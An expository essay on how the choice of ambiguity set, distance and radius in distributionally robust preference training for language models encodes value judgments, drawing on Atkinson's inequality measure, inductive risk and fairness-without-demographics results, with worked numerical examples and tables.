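# Ambiguity sets in robust alignment training as value judgments

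## What an ambiguity set is and what choosing one decides

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of methods for fitting a model or making a decision without knowing exactly which population it will be applied to. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the available data. In DRO, the developer specifies a set of possible populations, called the ambiguity set (or "uncertainty set" in some papers), and then minimizes the error on whichever population in the set has the highest error. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

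Researchers now use the same method in the stage of training that fits language models to human preferences. Here the populations are people with opinions about what a good answer looks like. A model that learned from one set of annotators will meet users of other ages, countries and convictions, and the ambiguity set determines which of these differences the training prepares it for. Papers tend to present the set as a technical ingredient. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026), for example, catalogues thirty uses of optimization and gives robust preference training one row, with "Wasserstein or KL ambiguity set" in the column for constraints. The set could also be described more strongly, as deciding which people the model protects and at whose expense. Whether that description is accurate depends on the details of the methods, starting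 with the data.

### From comparisons to a loss

Preference training starts from comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into numbers by supposing that each response has a hidden score r:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Each response has a single score for everybody, so if two groups of people disagree, the model can only treat the disagreement as noise around a common opinion. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as one reason preference training tends to follow the majority in the data.

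In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. The best language model under the penalized objective determines the scores, up to a constant that cancels in any comparison, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for them. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the starting model, σ for the logistic function and β for the strength of the penalty. The loss on one comparison is then

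ℓ = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person made. A loss of 0.2 means that probability was about 82%, and a loss of 2.0 means it was about 14%.

Suppose 90% of the comparisons have a loss of 0.2 and 10% have a loss of 2.0. The average is 0.38, which looks respectable even though the model is badly wrong about one choice in ten. The losses would be the same whether that tenth came from people who share a view the rest do not hold or from careless clicks scattered across the data.

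### The worst case within a radius

Let z stand for one comparison (the prompt, the two responses and the label), θ for the model's parameters, and P for the reference distribution, usually the training data. Robust training replaces the average loss under P with

min over θ of  max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of  E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)]

Here D measures how far an alternative population Q is from the data, and the radius ρ is the largest distance allowed. The inner problem finds the population in the set on which the current model has the highest expected loss. The outer problem adjusts the model to lower that loss, and training alternates between the two. If Q can only reweight existing comparisons, the inner problem reduces to finding the worst-case weights. If the badly served tenth in the example can grow by ten percentage points, its weight rises from 10% to 20% and the expected loss rises from 0.38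 to 0.56. The weights depend only on loss, so nobody has to identify who is in that tenth.

The radius of an ambiguity set concerns how much the people giving preferences may change. It is easy to confuse with the penalty that RLHF and DPO already use to restrict how far the model drifts from its starting point, because both limit a divergence.

Robust preference training prepares for the worst population in the ambiguity set. This is an attitude to uncertainty that no theorem requires. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) also describes an optimistic criterion, based on the best population in the set, and a weighted mixture of the pessimistic and optimistic criteria that goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz.

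### Four distances

Write p(z) for the probability of a comparison under the data and q(z) for its probability under the alternative population. Logarithms are natural throughout. The four distances in common use are these:

- Chi-squared: Σ (q(z) − p(z))² / p(z). This is the squared relative change in each comparison's weight, averaged over the data.
- Total variation: ½ Σ |q(z) − p(z)|. This is the fraction of the population that one would have to replace to get from P to Q.
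- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ q(z) log[q(z)/p(z)]. This is the average log-ratio of new weight to old, taken over the new population.
- Wasserstein: the minimum, over all plans γ for turning P into Q, of Σ γ(z, z′) c(z, z′). The plan γ states how much probability moves from comparison z to comparison z′, and the transport cost c is the price per unit of making that move. (Higher-order versions raise the cost to a power and take a root at the end.)

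These formulas limit how large a group can become before the population leaves the set. Under the first three, enlarging a group to a given share produces the smallest divergence when all its comparisons are scaled up by the same factor, so each sum reduces to one term for the group and one for everyone else. For a group with a 5% share and a radius of 0.1 under chi-squared, the largest possible share q solves (q − 0.05)² / (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.1, which gives 11.9%. The other entries are calculated in the same way. The Wasserstein rows assume that every other person's comparison is the same distance from one in the group.

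| Distance, radius 0.1 | Group with 5% of the data | Group with 1% | Group absent from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 11.9% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Total variation | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| KL | 17.3% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Wasserstein, transport cost 0.5 | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Wasserstein, transport cost 4 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

No distance gives every group the most room. At a common radius of 0.1, KL gives the 5% group more room than total variation does, but gives the 1% group less. Adjusting the radii so that the distances agree for one group can leave them unequal for another. With radii of 0.21 for chi-squared, 0.10 for total variation and 0.07 for KL, the 5% group could reach 15% under each distance, but a group that starts at 30% could reach 51%, 40% and 48% respectively. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares distances after setting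 each radius so that the set contains the true distribution with more than 95% probability. This is a fairer comparison than one that uses a common radius of 0.1, though the sets still differ.

The convention used to define chi-squared also matters. Kuhn and colleagues define it as above, but a widely used family of divergences includes it with a factor of one half. Under that convention, a radius of 0.1 lets the 5% group reach 14.7% instead of 11.9%, so a reader told only that a method used "chi-squared, radius 0.1" cannot tell which limit applies.

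The last column of the table shows the sharpest contrast. Under KL and chi-squared, any population that contains something the data lack is infinitely far away, so people whom nobody asked stay at zero however large the radius. Total variation in its standard form allows them a share, which is 10% in the table. But most of the literature, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, uses a restricted form that admits only what the data already contain, and this reduces the 10% to zero. A program that only reweights its training examples imposes the same restriction, whether or not its developers chose it. KL also gives different results if its two arguments are swapped. With the data in first place, a group absent from them can reach 9.5% at radius 0.1, and the 5% group can reach 20.6%.

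Some people's comparisons also lose weight in the worst case. Under the restricted form of total variation, the worst case moves probability from the comparisons with the lowest loss to those with the highest, so a group that the model serves very well can drop out of the objective entirely. Under KL, every comparison in the data keeps some weight until the radius is large enough for those with the highest loss to receive all of it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review that shares its main title with Kuhn's survey, reports a classification of divergences by whether they can "suppress" a scenario that the data contain and whether they can "pop" one that the data lack.

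Wasserstein distances measure how much probability has to move and how far, like reshaping one pile of sand into another, so the two distributions need not overlap. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the approach for cases where KL breaks down because two distributions have little in common, and they stress that the designer defines what counts as close by choosing the transport cost. If every change has a cost of 1, the distance is total variation. Any other cost extends protection further towards people whose comparisons it places near the data. In the table, the same radius admits an absent group at 20% of the population or at 2.5%, depending only on the cost someone assigned. Wasserstein DPO, one of the two methods that Xu and colleagues propose, also depends on this choice.

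### Temperature in place of a radius

Many KL methods never mention a radius when they run. Instead of forbidding populations beyond a limit, they charge for distance at a rate τ, the temperature (no relation to the setting of that name that governs how randomly a chatbot writes). The inner problem then has a closed solution:

max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] − τ KL(Q, P) } = τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)]

The worst-case weights are proportional to p(z) exp(ℓ(z)/τ). They stay close to the data distribution p when the temperature τ is high, and concentrate on the examples with the highest losses as τ falls.

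The version with a radius connects to this one through a second minimization, which Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, state in terms of 1/τ:

max over Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ] = min over τ > 0 of { τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] + τρ }

For any given set of losses, then, each radius corresponds to a temperature. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the divergence of the weights from the data rises strictly as the temperature falls, unless all losses are equal. In the 90/10 example, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to a temperature of about 1.59, at which the badly served tenth carries 25.7% of the weight and the expected loss is 0.66. At a temperature of 1, the tenth carries 40%, which corresponds to a radius of 0.31. The correspondence ends at a radius of log 10, or about 2.30, where the tenth has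 all the weight.

But training lowers the losses. Suppose the loss on the minority comparisons falls from 2.0 to 1.1 while the loss on the others stays at 0.2. If the radius is held at 0.1, the minority tenth keeps its 25.7% of the weight, and the matching temperature drops to 0.79. If the temperature is held at 1.59, the tenth's weight falls to 16.4%, which corresponds to a radius of only 0.019. Either choice could be defended, but they commit to different treatment of the minority. A fixed radius keeps the group's extra weight the same for as long as its loss is higher, while a fixed temperature reduces that extra weight as the gap in loss narrows.

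Jin and colleagues fix the radius and compute the temperature afresh for every batch. In the KL version of robust DPO, Xu and colleagues instead fix the temperature, which they call "some constant" in their statement of the worst case, and label their runs by it, with values from 0.005 to 0.1. With the losses in the 90/10 example, even the mildest of these values, 0.1, would put almost all the weight on the 10 percent. Losses in real batches may be much closer together, which would make the weights less extreme. One needs the losses as well as the temperature to know how large a shift in the population a model was trained to withstand.

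### What may vary, how distance is measured, and how far

Choosing an ambiguity set involves several decisions that a developer can make separately. One is what may vary. Jin and colleagues cut each response into short spans at points where the model was unsure of its next word, then trained against the worst-case reweighting of those spans. With their chi-squared radius of 0.1, spans that make up 5% of a batch could rise to 11.9% of the weight, and with their KL radius of 0.01 they could rise to 8.4%. The formulas are the ones in the table, but here they reweight pieces of text rather than groups of people. The work aims at steadier mathematical reasoning and coding, so benchmark scores are enough to determine whether the radius was a good choice. Accuracy on a set of competition problems was 4.4 percentage points higher than with the same training without the robust step.

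Xu and colleagues let the distribution of whole comparisons vary to guard against preference shift, the difference between the preferences in the data and those of the eventual users. But each comparison includes its prompt, so a change in what people ask counts toward the radius just as a change in what they want does, and the worst case will involve whichever change raises the loss more. Someone who cares only about disagreement over values would have to hold the prompts fixed and let only the labels vary. Other methods let only the shares of groups listed by the developer change.

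The next choice is the distance, which for Wasserstein methods includes the transport cost. The radius has a meaning only once the distance is chosen, because a value such as 0.1 means different things under different distances. Under chi-squared, one can translate the radius into a minimum protected group size, which makes it easier to argue about.

Training without robustness still involves these decisions. At radius zero the set holds a single population, the data, and the method becomes ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes this for Wasserstein sets, and also notes that a large enough radius leaves only the single worst case. In ordinary training, each group's influence on the average matches its share of the comparisons, so a group that supplied 5% has 5% of the influence and a group that supplied none has none. Whoever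 recruited the annotators has therefore set the weights, perhaps according to what was cheap or quick. Ordinary training also makes about the strongest assumption available, that the people who use the model will resemble the people who labelled its data.

The statistical case against treating the choice of radius as a value judgment is serious, but it holds only when users come from the same population as the annotators. A finite sample never matches its source exactly, and an ambiguity set can cover that error. Kuhn and colleagues describe sets whose radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so that the robust problem becomes the ordinary one. They also show that for many models a Wasserstein set acts as a regularizer, a standard guard against fitting noise. On this view, the radius is an engineering quantity with a right answer, and whom it protects is a side effect. The argument does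 not extend to preference shift, because collecting more comparisons from the same annotators does not make the data more representative of a different population.

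## Atkinson's inequality measure: an economic precedent

Economists faced a comparable problem when they measured income inequality. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson showed that the statistics they had used for decades, which looked purely descriptive, contain an unstated judgment about how much inequality matters. He proposed a measure that makes this judgment an explicit parameter, so that readers can see which value someone chose and try another.

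### The judgment inside a statistic

The most widely used measure of inequality is the Gini index, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini devised in 1914. It is zero when all incomes are equal and approaches one when a single person has everything. The index has weights built into it, although it looks neutral because nobody has to set a parameter to calculate it. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains that it corresponds to adding up incomes with weights based on rank. The richest person's income has a weight of 1, the next richest person's a weight of 2, and so on down to the poorest. Moving $100 from a richer to a poorer person therefore counts as a larger improvement when more people rank between them, regardless of the size of the gap between their incomes. One could defend that view, but Creedy suspects that many people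 who quote Gini figures do not know they are relying on it.

Atkinson imagined an independent judge who looks at a whole distribution of incomes. He asked what income, if everybody had it, the judge would consider exactly as good as the unequal distribution. Economists call this the equally distributed equivalent. For incomes y₁ to yₙ, Atkinson's version is

y_e = [ (1/n) Σ yᵢ^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε))

and his index of inequality is A = 1 − y_e / (mean income). The parameter ε is the judge's aversion to inequality. When ε is zero, the equivalent is simply the mean. As ε grows, the equivalent falls toward the lowest income in the population. (At ε = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean.)

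Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, consider two families with incomes of $45,000 and $5,000, for a mean of $25,000. At ε = 0.5 the equivalent is $20,000, so the judge would give up 20% of all income to make the two families equal. At ε = 2 it is $9,000, and the judge would give up 64%.

The choice of ε can also change how countries rank on the same income data. In Gaspar and colleagues' data for 2015, the United States had a mean income of $24,128, compared with $18,495 in Sweden and $18,176 in the United Kingdom. With ε at 1.5, Sweden's equivalent income is higher than that of the United States, and at 2 the United Kingdom's is higher too. Compared with a ranking by mean income, 18 of the 139 countries drop two or more places when ε is 0.2, and 71 do so when ε is 2.

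### Okun's leaky bucket

Few people could say offhand what their own ε is. In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun offered a way to find out, in a passage that The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment* reproduces. Okun considered the richest 5% of American families, who had about $45,000 a year after tax, and the poorest 20%, who had about $5,000. A tax of $4,000 on each rich family could in principle give each poor family $1,000. But the money has to travel in a leaky bucket, with some lost to administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun asked his readers how much leakage they would accept and still support the plan. He told them, "Your answer cannot be right or wrong," and gave his own limit as 60%.

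An answer to Okun's question determines ε. In Atkinson's formula, an extra dollar for someone with income y is worth an amount proportional to y^(−ε). For a small transfer, the largest acceptable leak b therefore satisfies

(rich income / poor income)^ε = 1 / (1 − b)

With an income ratio of 9 and a leak of 60%, ε is 0.42. Gaspar and colleagues calculate 0.43 for the full $4,000 transfer. Someone with an ε of 2 would accept a leak of nearly 99% between the same two families. Creedy notes that Atkinson had used this kind of reasoning in 1970 to show readers what different values of ε imply. Surveys have usually found values between 0.2 and 2, though the result depends heavily on how the researchers ask the question.

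### Temperature as inequality aversion

Atkinson's formula suits things people want more of, such as income, but a loss is something to reduce. Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, show that economists cannot simply replace income with a harm such as pollution, because the judge would then rate a distribution more highly when pollution rose. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* adds that the formula would put more weight on the people who suffer the harm least. The same would happen with training losses. In the 90/10 example, with losses of 0.2 and 2.0, the formula with ε = 0.5 would give each well-served comparison about 3.2 times the weight of each badly served one.

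Sheriff and Maguire find a different formula more convenient for harms. Economists name it after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. Kolm had published ideas similar to Atkinson's in 1969, and Aaberge (2017) and sixteen co-authors recall that Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own article. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, use the Kolm-Pollak formula to decide where to put supermarkets. For distances z₁ to z_N that residents have to travel, the equally distributed equivalent is

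K(z) = −(1/κ) log[ (1/N) Σ exp(−κ zᵢ) ]

with κ negative because distance is a burden. If three residents travel no distance and a fourth travels 400, the mean is 100. The equivalent is 143 at moderate aversion and 389 at very high aversion, close to the maximum.

Replacing the distances with losses and setting κ = −1/τ turns the formula into τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)], the penalized KL loss. Inequality aversion is therefore inversely proportional to temperature. The equivalent loss is the loss that, if every comparison had it, would count as equally bad as the actual losses.

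Okun's question also applies here. Suppose a change to the model slightly raises the loss on one comparison from the well-served 90% and lowers it on one from the badly served 10%. Because the two losses differ by 1.8, the change is worthwhile if the reduction is at least a fraction exp(−1.8/τ) of the increase. The remaining fraction, 1 − exp(−1.8/τ), is the largest acceptable leak.

| Training on the 90/10 example | Equivalent loss | Largest acceptable leak |
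|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.38 | 0% |
| Temperature 5 | 0.41 | 30% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.96 | 97% |

A developer can form an opinion about a leak more easily than about a temperature. One who shared Okun's limit of 60% would need a temperature of about 1.96 here. Horton and colleagues adjust κ to the scale of the data and report that the resulting aversion is typically between 0.5 and 2, which corresponds to temperatures between about 2.3 and 0.57 on the 90/10 losses. At 0.1, the highest temperature that Xu and colleagues used for robust DPO, a reduction in the higher loss would justify an increase in the lower loss up to 65 million times as large, if their losses were this far apart.

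The two formulas differ in which changes leave inequality the same. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024), Atkinson's equivalent is scale invariant, so multiplying every income by the same number leaves his index unchanged. The Kolm-Pollak equivalent is translation invariant, so inequality depends on the absolute gap. Halving every loss in the example would reduce the gap from 1.8 to 0.9 and, at a temperature of 1, the acceptable leak from 83% to 59%.

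Because the loss is itself a logarithm, the probability that the model assigned to a person's choice can also be treated as that person's income. The penalized KL loss is then minus the logarithm of Atkinson's own equivalent, with ε = 1 + 1/τ. A temperature of 1 gives an ε of 2, and ordinary training corresponds to an infinite temperature, where ε is 1 rather than 0. The acceptable leak under ordinary training is therefore zero when measured in loss, but 83% between the two groups in the example when measured in probability. Whether the ordinary average is neutral about inequality depends on which of these quantities one thinks matters to people, and that cannot be determined from the algebra.

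These methods differ substantially from Atkinson's index, which compares people. They usually compare labelled pairs, so an annotator who labelled forty pairs counts forty times.

### A trade-off between the mean and the spread

The connection with inequality extends beyond KL. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, show that when the radius is small, minimizing the worst-case loss is almost the same as minimizing the mean loss plus a penalty for spread. The choice of divergence determines how spread is measured. For chi-squared and other smooth divergences, including KL, it is the standard deviation. For total variation it is the range, meaning the gap between the highest loss and the lowest. With chi-squared defined without the factor of one half, and total variation with it, the worst-case losses are approximately

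chi-squared: mean + √ρ × standard deviation

total variation: mean + ρ × range

In the 90/10 example the standard deviation is 0.54 and the range is 1.8. At a radius of 0.1 the worst-case losses are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.56, but the choice makes a large difference when the developer has to pick between models. A second model could have the same mean loss of 0.38, but a loss of 3.0 on 1% of comparisons and about 0.35 on the rest. Its standard deviation would be only 0.26, while its range would be 2.65.

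| Worst-case loss at radius 0.1 | First model: 10% badly served | Second model: 1% very badly served |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Total variation | 0.56 | 0.64 |

A developer who uses chi-squared would choose the second model, and one who uses total variation would choose the first. They disagree about whether it is worse to fail one person in ten or to fail one in a hundred more severely. Philosophers have long debated such questions, and a preference for smooth functions is unlikely to settle them.

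Gotoh and colleagues show that the penalty for Wasserstein sets depends instead on the steepest rise in loss per unit of transport cost, starting from any point in the data. A model with equal losses on all its training examples can still receive a large penalty if its loss would rise sharply on some nearby example.

Gotoh and colleagues also give an example in which two kinds of robustness change a decision in opposite directions. A shop must decide how much stock to order without knowing what demand will be. The order that minimizes expected cost is 24 units. A chi-squared set raises it to 44, while a set that caps each scenario's weight at a fixed multiple of its original weight lowers it to 18. The second set reduces the spread among the good outcomes, which leaves the shop more exposed to the bad ones. The size of the set also matters. A small chi-squared radius lowers expected profit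 from 13.2 to 10.3 and the measure of spread from 211 to 190. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting this trade-off and choosing a point on it. They add that no radius is "correct", because the choice depends on the decision maker and the context.

### Inductive risk

A developer may set a radius only because she wants a model that still works if its users differ from its annotators, without having any view about inequality. Her choice still involves values, according to what philosophers of science call the argument from inductive risk.

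Richard Rudner's classic 1953 argument is that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to decisions that come before the conclusion. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, where pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue. Calling borderline slides malignant produces more false alarms, while calling them benign misses more real tumours. Someone has to choose between these errors before there are any results to interpret.

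The choice of a radius has the same structure. If the radius is too small and the population shifts, the model performs badly for some group. If it is too large, training sacrifices average performance to guard against a population that never appears, and may give extra weight to mislabelled data. These errors harm different people. A developer cannot be certain of avoiding both, so she has to decide how much of one to risk to avoid the other.

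Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. This is reasonable for a scientist writing a paper, but harder to apply to a developer who has to release one model. She could train several models at different radii and let someone else choose, and the plots that Gotoh and colleagues recommend would make that choice easier. The person choosing would then be making the value judgment.

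Evidence about how far populations tend to shift can rule out many values of the radius as too small or needlessly large, so the choice is not a matter of taste. The argument from inductive risk concerns the choice among the remaining values.

### Beliefs and caution

The most direct objection to this comparison is that an ambiguity set describes uncertainty about facts. Atkinson's judge knows everyone's income and dislikes the inequality, whereas the developer lists possible users without knowing who they will be. On this view, the shared formula is a coincidence, and "inequality aversion" is the wrong name for temperature.

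Atkinson took his function from work on risk, as Creedy explains. Gaspar and colleagues warn against using estimates of people's risk aversion as estimates of their inequality aversion, even though the formula is the same. But the two attitudes can coincide. Sheriff and Maguire ask which group a cautious person would join if she knew how outcomes were distributed in each group but would receive an outcome at random from the group she chose. Her caution about her own prospects then affects her choice in the same way as an aversion to inequality would.

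Economists have studied the worst-case rule as a theory of choice, and their results weaken the objection further. The starting point is an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 green balls than on one with an unknown mixture, which is hard to explain if they assign a single probability to each colour. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler replaced one of the standard axioms of rational choice with weaker conditions. One of these is that a person who is indifferent between two uncertain options does not object to mixing them as a hedge. They proved that anyone whose choices satisfy their axioms acts as if maximizing

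min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[utility]

This rule is called maxmin expected utility. With loss in place of utility, it is the rule that DRO applies.

The set 𝒬 in this theorem comes from the person's choices and need not consist of the populations that the evidence leaves open. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, observe that the set's size reflects both how little the person knows and how cautious they are.

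The 90/10 example shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Suppose one developer is certain that the badly served tenth will make up 20% of users. Another thinks its share could be anywhere from 10% to 20% and prepares for the worst. A third thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 30% and gives equal weight to the best and worst cases, as Hurwicz's criterion allows. All three calculate an expected loss of 0.56, and they would train the model in the same way as long as the minority's loss stayed higher than the majority's. Their beliefs and attitudes to uncertainty differ, but nobody could recover either from the trained model.

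Only the first of these developers relies on beliefs alone, and she does not need a robust method. She can reweight the data to match her forecast and minimize the ordinary average. A developer with several forecasts could also assign each a probability and average them. If she takes the worst case instead, she adds caution on top of her beliefs about the facts.

A developer can specify her beliefs and her caution separately. Bariletto and colleagues build a method for this on another economic model, smooth ambiguity aversion. A probability distribution over possible populations represents the developer's beliefs, and the curvature of a second function represents her caution. If that function is exponential, the result is the Kolm-Pollak formula again, applied to the expected losses of whole populations instead of the losses on single comparisons.

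## Fairness without demographic data: the radius as a minimum group size

A developer could set the radius by first deciding the size of the smallest group that the model must not serve badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows how to convert that size into a chi-squared radius. The method limits the loss of every group above the chosen size, and the developer needs no record of who belongs to which group.

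### Users who leave

Their example is a speech recognizer that works well on average but makes many errors with minority accents. They attribute this to training that minimizes the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. They assume that users come from several groups and that the developer doesn't know the number of groups, their sizes, or who is in them.

The problem can get worse over time, because people stop using a product that serves them badly. In the paper's model, the developer retrains in rounds on data from current users, and the size of group k changes as follows:

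users in the next round = λ_k ν(R_k) + b_k

Here λ_k is the group's current number of users, R_k is its average loss, ν(R_k) is the fraction of its users who stay when the loss is R_k, and b_k is the number of new users. A group with a high loss shrinks, supplies less data, and so has less influence on the next model. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

A disparity between groups can develop even from perfect equality. Suppose a model has to guess a single number. The right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, the loss is the squared error, and a fraction exp(−loss) of users stay. When the groups are equally large, the best guess is 0 and everybody has a loss of 1. The paper shows that this balance is unstable. The equation implies that a small imbalance grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 10%, in each round, until the model gives one group its exact answer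 and ignores the other. This result depends on how strongly departures respond to loss. If the fraction who stay were exp(−1.5 × loss), the balance would be stable, because equal numbers of newcomers would restore it faster than departures disturbed it.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop and notes that it may be hard to detect, since the remaining data come only from people who stayed. Language models can also develop disparities without anyone leaving. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that repeated training on synthetic text widened demographic disparities, even as the models got better at predicting the next word. But *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated fine-tuning usually left a model's traits unchanged or weakened them. Traits did amplify when each cycle of DPO built on the previous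 one, but this effect disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

### From a group's share to a radius

The central result in Hashimoto and colleagues is their Proposition 2. If a minority group makes up a share α of the population, its average loss is no higher than the worst-case loss over a chi-squared set with radius

r = (1/α − 1)²

A developer who wants to protect every group with at least 10% of the data would therefore use a radius of 81. Reducing the worst-case loss then lowers an upper bound on the loss of each such group, whoever its members are.

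The proof relies on the population P being a mixture of the group's own distribution P_k, with weight α, and everybody else's. The group's density p_k is therefore at most 1/α times the population's density p at any point. The paper uses this to bound every term of the chi-squared average, (p_k/p − 1)², by (1/α − 1)². This step works only for groups with up to half the data, because the term equals 1 wherever p_k is zero, and the bound is below 1 when α is more than 1/2.

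The paper stops there, but the same fact gives a much smaller radius. Expanding the square turns the divergence into an average over the group's own data:

χ²(P_k, P) = E_{P_k}[p_k/p] − 1 ≤ 1/α − 1

This holds for a group of any size, and it is exact when the group's data do not overlap with anyone else's. A radius of 9 is therefore enough for a 10% group, and a radius of 81 covers every group that makes up at least 1/82 of the data, or about 1.2%.

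| Smallest group the developer wants to protect | Radius from Proposition 2 | Sufficient radius | Smallest group that the Proposition 2 radius covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 81 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 361 | 19 | 0.28% |
| 1% | 9,801 | 99 | 0.01% |

The training objective in the paper widens the set again. Instead of searching for the worst population directly, Hashimoto and colleagues use an equivalent formula:

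worst-case loss = min over η of { C (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²])^½ + η }

Only the part of each loss above the threshold η counts, so examples with losses below η have no weight. The constant C grows with the radius. The paper takes the formula from John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong, whose *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) defines chi-squared with a factor of one half. Hashimoto's team define it without the half but keep a 2 in C that belongs with Duchi and Namkoong's definition. For a 10% group, their C corresponds to a radius of 162, which covers groups down to 0.6%. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the constant without the extra 2.

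This protection is demanding because the set must contain a population consisting entirely of the group. At a radius of 0.1, only a group that already made up 91% of the data could become the whole population.

A group protected in one round may be too small to be protected in the next, but Hashimoto and colleagues give a condition under which it will stay large enough. Suppose the minimum size is 10%, a group supplies 20% of newcomers, and no group keeps more than 90% of its users. The group will stay above 10% if its loss is low enough for at least 80% of its members to remain. To check this, the developer would have to know how people respond to bad service, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

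### A simulation and a typing test

The simulation begins with two groups of equal size. Each gains 1,000 newcomers per round and loses users in proportion to the model's error rate on that group. One classifier works well for both groups, but the best classifier for either group alone is right only half the time on the other. In most runs under average-loss training, random fluctuations caused the model's accuracy on one group to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds. At 50% accuracy, that group would level off at 2,000 users and make up a shrinking share of the data as the well-served group kept growing.

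With robust training and a minimum group size of 20%, accuracy held at about 80%. In another test with unequal groups, accuracy for the minority group was still 75% when that group made up 1% of the data. The method offers no guarantee for a group that small, but the loose radius may have helped.

In the second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple predictive-text systems on 366,361 tweets from two estimated demographic groups, one writing in African-American English and the other in Standard American English. They set the African-American English share at five levels between 10% and 90%, and at each level trained one system on the average loss and one with DRO. They recruited 1,000 crowd workers, 50 for each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets on a virtual keyboard that suggested words, rated the task from 1 to 5, and said whether they would use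 such a system for their own writing.

Nobody used a system for more than one round, so the researchers interpolated between the survey answers and fed the results into their model of departures. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse.

These results are useful evidence about a mechanism but weaker evidence about minority users. A "minority user" was anyone given African-American English tweets to copy, whether or not they spoke the dialect. The satisfaction score came from asking workers how happy they were with the whole task. Their comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not capture.

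### What a minimum group size leaves undecided

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that many other ambiguity sets would also bound group losses. They chose chi-squared because it is "straightforward to optimize" and "empirically outperformed" other divergences of the same family. The experiments they describe compare it only with average-loss training, so it is unclear whose losses they used to compare the divergences. This matters because the set that does best for the worst-off 10% may not do best for the worst-off 1%.

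Duchi and Namkoong discuss an alternative that matches the stated aim exactly. It allows any population in which no example has more than 1/α times its original weight, so the worst-case loss is the average loss over the worst-served fraction α of the data. This average is known in finance as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For a minimum group size of 10%, no example can have more than ten times its original weight.

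Each set in the following table contains every group that makes up at least 10% of the data. The sets differ in how much weight the worst case can put on a much smaller collection of examples.

| Ambiguity set | Largest share that 1% of the data can reach |
|---|---|
| CVaR, maximum weight 10 times the original | 10% |
| Chi-squared, radius 9 | 31% |
| KL, radius 2.30 | 64% |
| Total variation, radius 0.9 | 91% |
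| Chi-squared, radius 81 | 91% |

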